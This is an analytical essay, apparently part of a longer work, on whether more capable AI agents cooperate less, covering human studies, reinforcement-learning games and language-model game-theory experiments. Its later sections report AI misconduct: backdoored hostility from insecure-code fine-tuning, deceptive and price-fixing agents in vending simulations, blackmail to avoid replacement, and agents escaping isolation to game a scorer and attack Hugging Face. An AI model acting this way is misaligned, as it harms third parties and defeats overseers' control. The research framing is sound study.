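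*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that had tried to make people more intuitive or more reflective, and found support for the hypothesis. However, methods in this literature vary a good deal, with some experimenters setting time limits and others telling people to trust emotion over reason. In larger pools that include the replication, most of the remaining effect comes from the instructions about emotion, and without them the effect is only about one percentage point. Such instructions may change how people think, but they may also hint at how the experimenter wants people to behave.

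*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* reports an experiment with about 1,600 people in which average contributions were slightly higher with a delay (6.50) than under time pressure (6.20). The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that reflection makes people generous. But experiments with time pressure now give little support to the claim that people are cooperative until they think about it. Whether a language model becomes less cooperative when it writes out its reasoning is a separate question that needs tests on language models.

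### Apples and wolves

Researchers can set a learning algorithm's motive exactly and then vary its ability. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) did this with pairs of agents. Each agent was rewarded only for its own results, so *w* was zero in its rewards. Each used a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that learns to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. These networks were very small by today's standards, normally with two layers of 32 units, and the work predates agents built on language models.

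In a game called Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which grow back after a while. Each apple is worth 1 point. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. The shooter earns nothing for the hits but can collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards didn't learn to attack. A hostile agent would still have had a reason to fire there, to keep its rival from getting apples. These agents attacked when removing a competitor let them collect more apples, which is what we would expect from self-interest alone.

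In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a moving prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before striking. They cooperated more when joint captures earned larger rewards and when a wolf could be farther from the prey and still get a reward.

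Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves. They treated firing in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack as defection.

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| More weight on later rewards | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |

Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games because attacking was harder to learn in the apple-gathering game, while cooperating was harder to learn in Wolfpack. An agent can gather apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to track the rival and aim. In Wolfpack, an agent can ignore its partner if it hunts alone, but has to coordinate with it to cooperate. In both games, the larger network was better at learning the behaviour that required attention to the other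 agent. A small network that rarely fires may be bad at aiming, so its peacefulness isn't evidence that it cares about its rival.

Yet both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers showed this by training aggressive and peaceful agents in different conditions and pairing them in every combination. In Gathering, a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one did worse than either of two aggressive agents facing each other, because those two took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples. No one could predict from the payoffs alone that a more capable learner would fight more in one game and less in the other.

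The effect of patience is more surprising, since Jones partly attributes cooperation in intelligent groups to their patience. In Gathering, an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later. If an agent values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of one now, but at 90% it is worth only 0.07. The more patient agent therefore has more reason to attack. Patience favours cooperation among people when defecting leads a partner to retaliate later, whereas in Gathering it often led to a later reward.

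More experience had the opposite effect. Agents with more past play to learn from became better at dodging the beam, which made attacks less rewarding, and better at joining their partner in Wolfpack. So even in these two small games, making agents more capable in different ways had different effects on how they treated each other.

The agents also had two limitations that matter for comparisons with people. Each treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about how its own behaviour would affect what the other learned, and each learned alongside only one partner. An agent trained with many kinds of partner would have more reason to work out which kind it was facing, as Proto's students had to do with every new match. It might then learn that only some partners reward cooperation.

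### When algorithms cooperate against customers

Cooperation among agents may harm everyone else. Suppose two shops stock the same item, which costs them £6, and 100 customers each buy one from the cheaper shop. If both shops charge £10, they split the customers and each make a profit of £200. If one cuts its price to £9, it gets all the customers and makes £300, while the other makes nothing. If both charge £9, each makes £150. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high, and when both shops cooperate, customers pay £100 more in total than they would at £9.

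The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can learn by themselves to keep prices above the competitive level, even when they cannot communicate. In a simulated market, programs set prices repeatedly, and each learned by trial and error which prices earned it the most profit. When a rival cut its price, a program punished it by also charging less for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

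The programs had no concern for each other and no ill will towards customers, who were only a source of profit. Like Proto's students, they sustained cooperation by responding to defection. Better learning could therefore make such programs more cooperative with one another and more harmful to the public, so a high rate of cooperation is reassuring only if it doesn't harm people outside the group.

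### From students to machines

Part of the human evidence should also apply to machines. When cooperation serves an agent's own goals, an agent that plans better and makes fewer careless errors should find it easier to sustain. This does not depend on what kind of brain the agent has or whether it cares about its partner.

The people in these experiments also shared human upbringings and broadly human motives, which machines may lack. The experiments therefore compared more and less intelligent people who probably valued others to a similar degree. The Swedish results in particular may depend on how intelligence and concern for others develop together in people, so they offer little guidance about a machine whose developers can raise its ability and set its reward separately.

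The students also had equal power, whatever their test scores. A student who defected could not stop the partner from defecting in the next round, whereas an agent in Gathering could temporarily remove its rival. This difference could reverse the effect of better reasoning. If a student could make a partner keep cooperating, defecting would earn the student 50 a round, or 200 over four rounds, compared with 192 for cooperating. A self-interested student who understood the game would then defect every time.

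## Do more capable language models cooperate less?

Experiments from 2025 suggest that more capable models cooperate less, at least if "more capable" means reasoning at greater length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested pairs of models from four developers, each pair made up of a reasoning model and a model that answers straight away. In its public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. Contributing 100 points therefore brings every player 50 points, but leaves the contributor 50 points worse off than keeping them would.

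Each model made this choice 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials, while o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released seven months later, contributed in 20. The table shows how often each model cooperated in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game (of 100) | Prisoner's dilemma (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
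| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without any reasoning, so models that answer without reasoning don't always cooperate. Claude hardly changed, and its comparison is the most controlled of the four because it uses one model with a setting switched on. The other pairs are separate models, which Li and Shirado assume share most of their training because their developers released them close together.

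They also tested GPT-4o with and without added reasoning. Because the model was the same throughout, differences in training can't explain the results. When GPT-4o had to write five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it cooperated in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one trial, its list of steps ended with a reminder to ensure its self-interest, although the prompt hadn't given it any goal.

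### Does reasoning make a model selfish or hostile?

A player who contributes in this game loses 50 points and gives the other three 150 between them. An agent that gives each of the others a weight of *w* should therefore contribute when *w* is above 1/3. Under the precision rule that Abels and colleagues used, an agent cooperates more than half the time if its *w* is above 1/3 and less than half the time if it is below, however carefully it chooses. GPT-4o cooperates more than half the time without reasoning and less than half the time with it. More careful use of the same preferences can't produce this change, so either reasoning changed the weight that the model's choices reflect, or its quick answer never depended on comparing payoffs. A model could, for example, answer by repeating the approving way people write about cooperation.

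The reasoning models weren't purely self-interested either. In the *dictator game*, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say. A purely self-interested player keeps everything, but o1 did so only 16% of the time and gave away 42 points on average. DeepSeek-V3 gave away about 49 points, yet it almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where giving up 100 points would have given its partner 200. No single *w* fits both choices, because giving points away one for one requires a *w* of at least 1, while cooperating in that prisoner's dilemma requires only a *w* above 1/2. A preference for equal outcomes would fit both if the model expected its partner to defect, because it would then defect to avoid ending up with less than its partner.

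Li and Shirado's punishment games offer some evidence about hostility. In one, the model sees a participant take points from another and can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. An agent with a *w* below −1/5 would do this, because it would value the taker's loss at more than the 6 points it gives up. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1 in 59. When the model itself was the victim of an uncooperative partner, GPT-4o punished the partner in 13 trials and o1 in 4. So o1 gave up points less often than GPT-4o, both to help others and to hurt them. Li and Shirado describe this as withdrawing from both cooperation and its enforcement. The DeepSeek and Claude models were less consistent, punishing more with reasoning in some games and less in others.

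### What happens when reasoning models play together repeatedly

Li and Shirado next had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. That is a ratio of more than five to one, in a game that can at most double what players start with. The totals make sense if they count only the group's gain beyond its starting points. Each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's wealth, so full cooperation for ten rounds would add 4,000. Including the 4,000 points the players started with, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740.

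In groups with two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, cooperation started at about 57% and ended below 50%. Over the rounds, GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group because they kept their own points and still received a share of what the others contributed. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

Proto's students knew that each pair had a 75% chance of meeting again. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, partly because a model might have read that cooperation benefits players in repeated games. An o1 player therefore had little reason to try to win its partners' goodwill in the first round. It had more reason after several rounds with the same group, but cooperation in the all-o1 groups stayed at about 20%.

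In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward and punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Each agent then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members split it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish it by taking away three. If everyone contributed fully and nobody used sanctions, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

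The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, contributed slightly more than the people in an earlier experiment with the same design, who averaged 18.3. The reasoning models contributed less. o1-mini averaged 5.4, and its agents left the group with sanctions and gradually stopped contributing. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

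OpenAI's o3-mini, which has three reasoning effort settings, doesn't fit this pattern. At higher settings, it contributed more but earned less. The last column shows what each agent would have earned from the same contributions without any punishment.

| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
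| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The growing gap between the last two columns therefore points to heavier punishment. At high effort, the agents contributed the most but ended up with less than if they had all kept their tokens and neither punished nor rewarded anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-effort version only once because it was expensive, so this result may be due to chance. Even so, the average contribution is a poor measure of how well a group is doing.

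### Newer models moved in both directions

The clear difference between conventional and reasoning models disappears in a larger comparison. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with people's rate of about 37% in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

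The models were much more alike in games that test strategic skill. In one, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so a good player has to work out what the others will pick and what they expect everyone else to pick. Scores for this kind of reasoning ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, and scores for coordinating with a partner ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Models with similar strategic skill therefore differed greatly in how often they cooperated.

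A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Newer generations cooperated more than their predecessors in some cases and less in others.

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

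If higher capability by itself lowered cooperation, Google's models should have become less cooperative too. Affonso attributes the differences to how each developer trains its models to behave, and suggests that Anthropic's method of training models against a written set of principles makes their behavior more consistent. This is plausible, but developers change many things at once between generations, so the data can't identify the cause, as Affonso acknowledges.

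Switching on extra reasoning barely changed how often models cooperated in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 39.3% in one setting and 39.8% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with thinking on. Li and Shirado found a far larger drop in Google's previous generation. One likely reason for the difference is that nearly all of Affonso's models wrote some explanation before choosing in both settings, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning. In Li and Shirado's test of GPT-4o, most of the drop in cooperation had already happened by the fifth or sixth reasoning step.

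Affonso also reports that larger models cooperated more than smaller ones from the same developer. Anthropic's four most capable models cooperated about 70% of the time, 30 percentage points more than the Haiku models. But the Haiku models played against other language models as well as simple programs, while the four larger models played only against programs such as *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Many of those programs reward cooperation, so the gap may come partly from the difference in opponents. The larger models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. The trends in the table are more reliable because all six models in it played the same set of matches. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, since it gives a total of 51,906 but assigns 54,560 to one of its two parts.

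### Cooperation until the last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play. A partner can't retaliate after the last round, so a self-interested agent that plans ahead might cooperate for nine rounds to keep its partner cooperating, then defect in the tenth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did roughly this. It cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth.

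Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't work out what the last round implies. The fall from nearly 100% in the first round is probably weak evidence of how the model responded to the approaching end, because its average would have fallen anyway. It cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and less than 5% of the time after an opponent defected, and some of its opponents were programs that always defect.

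GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, even with partners who had just cooperated. This is usually a poor strategy for a self-interested player in a long game. Under Affonso's standard payoffs, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat over ten rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, a total of 14. A player who always cooperates earns 30. Gemini 3 Pro's approach would earn 32 if the model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected.

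Until the final round, the model that does best for itself here behaves almost as cooperatively as a truly cooperative one. An average cooperation rate would hide the difference, which would matter most with an agent that no longer risked retaliation, such as the very powerful AI system in Salib and Goldstein's argument.

### Will models help when helping is free?

In a social dilemma, an agent gains something by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that gain. Ten copies of a model play office workers for 20 rounds. Each worker has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces of information that colleagues may hold. A public directory lists who holds each piece. A worker who sends a piece keeps a copy and loses nothing by sharing. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

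A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work completed 204 tasks. The eight language models completed between 6% and 79% of that number. Yadav and colleagues compared these results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only eight models, this estimate is very rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so more capable models could be considerably more cooperative or considerably less.

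Output also depends on competence, since an agent that forgets to ask for information will finish few tasks even if its colleagues are helpful. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their own work. A low score in this version suggests that agents withhold information. In the other, the system answered every request, so a low score suggests that agents fail to ask or to submit. The table gives results as a percentage of the simple program's output.

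| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when its colleagues' answers were guaranteed, so it understood the task. When requests were automated instead, it scored only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, unlike o3, answered its colleagues readily but failed to ask for what it needed.

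The agents also wrote private notes each round, which help explain o3's low score. In about 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". There was nothing to bargain for, because colleagues could share everything without losing anything.

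Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category as o3, but unwillingness explains o3-mini's results less convincingly. Having the system send requests should make the work easier, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. It still answered 76.5% of requests in that version, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information to finish. Hardly any of its notes mentioned withholding. Perhaps the many automatic requests distracted it from its other work. The test can separate unwillingness from incompetence only if automating one part of the job doesn't make the other parts harder.

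It would also be a mistake to call o3 hostile. An agent indifferent to others has no reason either to share for free or to refuse, and o3's notes suggest that it hoped to trade. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for every piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled. An agent that wanted to hold its colleagues back would have turned the bonus down. Simply spelling out the steps ("request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready") raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Still, the agents were told from the beginning to maximise the group's revenue, and o3 largely failed to follow that instruction when doing so earned it nothing.

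### Longer memory can make cooperation collapse

An agent with a longer memory can recognise a reliable partner and has more evidence about how others respond, which in theory should help cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with seven models that anyone can download and run. Two or three copies of a model played one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The researchers told the agents about this chance, instructed them to aim for long-term reward, and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80.

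Agents that could see no past rounds mostly defected. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see up to five past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, it then declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length.

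The agents harmed themselves by defecting. When Google's Gemma-3-12B could see 80 rounds of a trust game, its reward was 5.19, compared with 8.59 when it could see two. We can defend o1's choice to keep its points in a single public goods game as good reasoning by a selfish player, but we can't defend defection this way when agents will almost certainly meet again in the next round. These agents resemble the lower-scoring students in Proto's experiment, who did worse because small lapses led to long runs of mutual defection.

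Liu and colleagues think the written record itself keeps the conflict going. One stray defection provokes another, and both remain in the text the model reads before each choice. As defections accumulate, the model becomes more likely to continue the pattern. To test this, they replaced the history with an invented record of cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length, and much of the cooperation returned. Letting the agents choose without writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline as well, which is consistent with Li and Shirado's finding.

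But reasoning could also protect cooperation, depending on what it was about. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about future rounds and less about past ones. Liu and colleagues then further trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which weren't in the training examples. The researchers selected the examples only for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly to plan ahead and partly just to cooperate.

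### Why the experiments disagree

The same model can cooperate much more in one set-up than in another. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous contributor in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and Liu and colleagues list it among the models that cooperated consistently in several games. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. The model was equally capable in all three experiments, but the games, opponents and instructions differed. A difference of 50 percentage points between two models in one experiment may therefore be weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

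Instructions matter partly because researchers give models different goals. Li and Shirado gave no goal, which left open whether a model should act as a decent participant or solve an economics problem. Reasoning models may be more likely to treat the task as an economics problem, because they have usually had a lot of practice on problems with a correct answer. Liu and colleagues asked for long-term reward, and Yadav and colleagues asked for group revenue. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single games when told to maximise their own points, but these models are following instructions, so we can't infer their own *w* from the result.

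Models may also recognise the games and repeat textbook answers. Their training text includes a great deal of game theory, and replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters doesn't disguise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook answer for a single game is to defect, but many textbooks also describe tournaments of repeated games that tit-for-tat won, so a model's answer may depend on which passage its reasoning resembles. The results for reasoning models were different in the office task, which is less like anything in a textbook. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was the most helpful model there.

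High cooperation in weaker models can be a sign that they don't take their situation into account. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen-2.5-7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and two other models cooperated more with changing partners. This was a high-school project with one run of 100 rounds per condition, but it gives a reason not to treat the most cooperative model as the most benign. A better model might cooperate less only because it takes the rules into account.

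Reasoning is also a poor measure of the broad ability that Legg and Hutter call intelligence. Writing more steps gives a model more computation on one problem, but it may use that computation badly. If the goal was to collect points, the all-o1 groups did worse than the all-GPT-4o groups, although an o1 player in a mixed group outscored the GPT-4o players. Size and memory are also distinct from reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention simulations of a shared resource, such as a fishery, in which smaller models were often the ones that used it up. If cooperation falls when one ability increases, we can't conclude that it would also fall if all of them improved together.

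The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The models Li and Shirado tested came out in 2024 and early 2025. The newest in Affonso's comparison were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released more capable ones. Cooperation changed so much between generations in that comparison that an older model's score is a weak predictor of its successor's, even when the same company made both.

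## What leads capable AI agents to harm others in practice?

When a model defects in a laboratory game, another player loses some points. Agents with access to email, money and computer networks can do more damage, and by 2026 some had. This damage can have different causes. Training may have made an agent hostile, so that it aims to harm others. Someone may have told it to compete. Or it may be trying to finish a task while giving no weight to the harm it does to others. The cause matters because retraining a model to be less hostile won't help if its instructions caused the harm.

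### Hostile answers from training on bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) made the language model GPT-4o hostile using training examples that contained no hostile remarks. They *fine-tuned* the model, which means they gave it a short extra course of training after it was finished. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

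The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humanity, praised Nazi leaders or gave the user dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

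Two control experiments help to identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and fine-tuning on the same flawed code had little or none when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the flawed code, rather than the code itself, therefore made the difference. The model may have learned that it was playing an assistant who secretly harms its users, and kept playing that character when the subject changed.

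Training on 6,000 examples of bad code changed the model's attitude, though it would not have made the model better at planning or prediction. The orthogonality thesis allows for this. But training on one narrow kind of misconduct also changed what the model said about tyranny and war, which is evidence against the idea that developers can adjust each of a model's values separately.

These answers are weaker evidence of hostility than they sound. A model gives up nothing by writing that humans should be enslaved, so we can't infer that it would give something up to harm them. Most of the model's answers were also still harmless. But a hostile model might be hard to spot. When the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only if a request contained a certain marker, it also gave hostile answers mostly when the marker was present. A tester who didn't know about the marker would probably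 have judged the model safe.

### A contest to make money

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

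The July 2026 contest involved Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they all used human names. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the contest, describes how one price agreement collapsed. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

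Sol's move makes sense for an agent that cares only about profit. Like the shop that cut its price in the earlier example, Sol could expect to take its rivals' customers, at least until they responded.

The table combines balances from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, with the counts of broken truces in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Final balance in the 24 July round | Truces broken in all runs |
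|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus broke the most truces but didn't finish with the highest balance. Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus finished first with $11,182, but that figure is its average from the solo test. Opus may have broken more truces partly because it made more of them. To compare the models' reliability, we would need to know how many agreements each one entered.

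Opus misled others as well as its rivals. It invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It once recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar schemes.

Nobody enforced any rules. The models could report problems to "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it. It never acted, even when Sol demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus after Opus matched the $2.14 price. TechRepublic suggests that an agent in this position may learn that complaints and ethical limits make no difference to the outcome. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave if cheating were punished.

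Sol's demand for a fine could reflect either hostility or self-interest, because getting rid of a rival would also have brought Sol more customers. The wording of the instruction matters because a model that wants as much money as possible has a *w* of zero, while one that wants to finish ahead of its rivals has a *w* of −1. Сизов describes the mission as earning more than the other models, while Andon Labs scores the final balance. An employer who tells an agent to beat the competition may therefore get hostile-looking behaviour from a model with no hostile disposition.

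Other models' results don't suggest that dishonesty simply grows with business skill. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier models, joined fewer price cartels and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed this. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

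Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on its own, well above Opus 5's $11,182, so a model could succeed without a cartel. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

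All the customers and suppliers were simulated, and Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says it is unclear whether the models realised this. A person might lie in a board game about business and still deal honestly at work, but a model that can't tell a simulation from real work may lie in both.

A model can also contribute to harm by doing what a user asks, even when it isn't pursuing profit. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports a test in which the evaluation firm Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in images. On satellite photographs, Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, and its successor Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Cooperation rates also moved in opposite directions among newer models from different developers.

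### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic researchers staged the best-known example of an agent harming someone in pursuit of its own ends. For *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional company settings. In one setting, the model controlled a company email account and had the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

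When the model faced both replacement and a change in company direction that conflicted with its goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the misconduct almost disappeared. The models apparently used blackmail as a means to something else, since a model that simply wanted to hurt the executive could have exposed him even without the threat or the conflict.

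It is less clear what that something else was. Many models still used blackmail when the messages described a replacement that would pursue the same goal. Bostrom's sand-counter would have accepted a replacement that counted equally well. The models may have valued their own survival, overlooked the information about the replacement, or been continuing a story about a threatened machine.

Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers acknowledged much of this themselves. They had left the model few options besides failure and harm. They had also put the affair and the planned replacement close together in a short set of messages, which may have suggested that the model was supposed to use the affair to prevent the replacement. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticized research into AI scheming more broadly. They compared it to the ape-language studies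 of the 1970s, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were too ready to see human traits in animals.

One follow-up test gives some reason to doubt that the models were only playing along. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if it had been acting out the story it thought the testers wanted. But the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it judge a run to be real may also have made blackmail more likely. The experiment shows that these models were capable of blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't establish how often an employer should expect it.

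### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an incident that nobody had scripted. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, roughly 30–40% according to ExploitGym's developers.

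*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days spent at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages in under a week. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 later took part in the attack.

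The agents apparently wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and they hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help. Their motive seems to have had little to do with the company itself. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason that agents gave for joining. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain passwords and shared computing resources. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect agents to seek passwords and computing resources.

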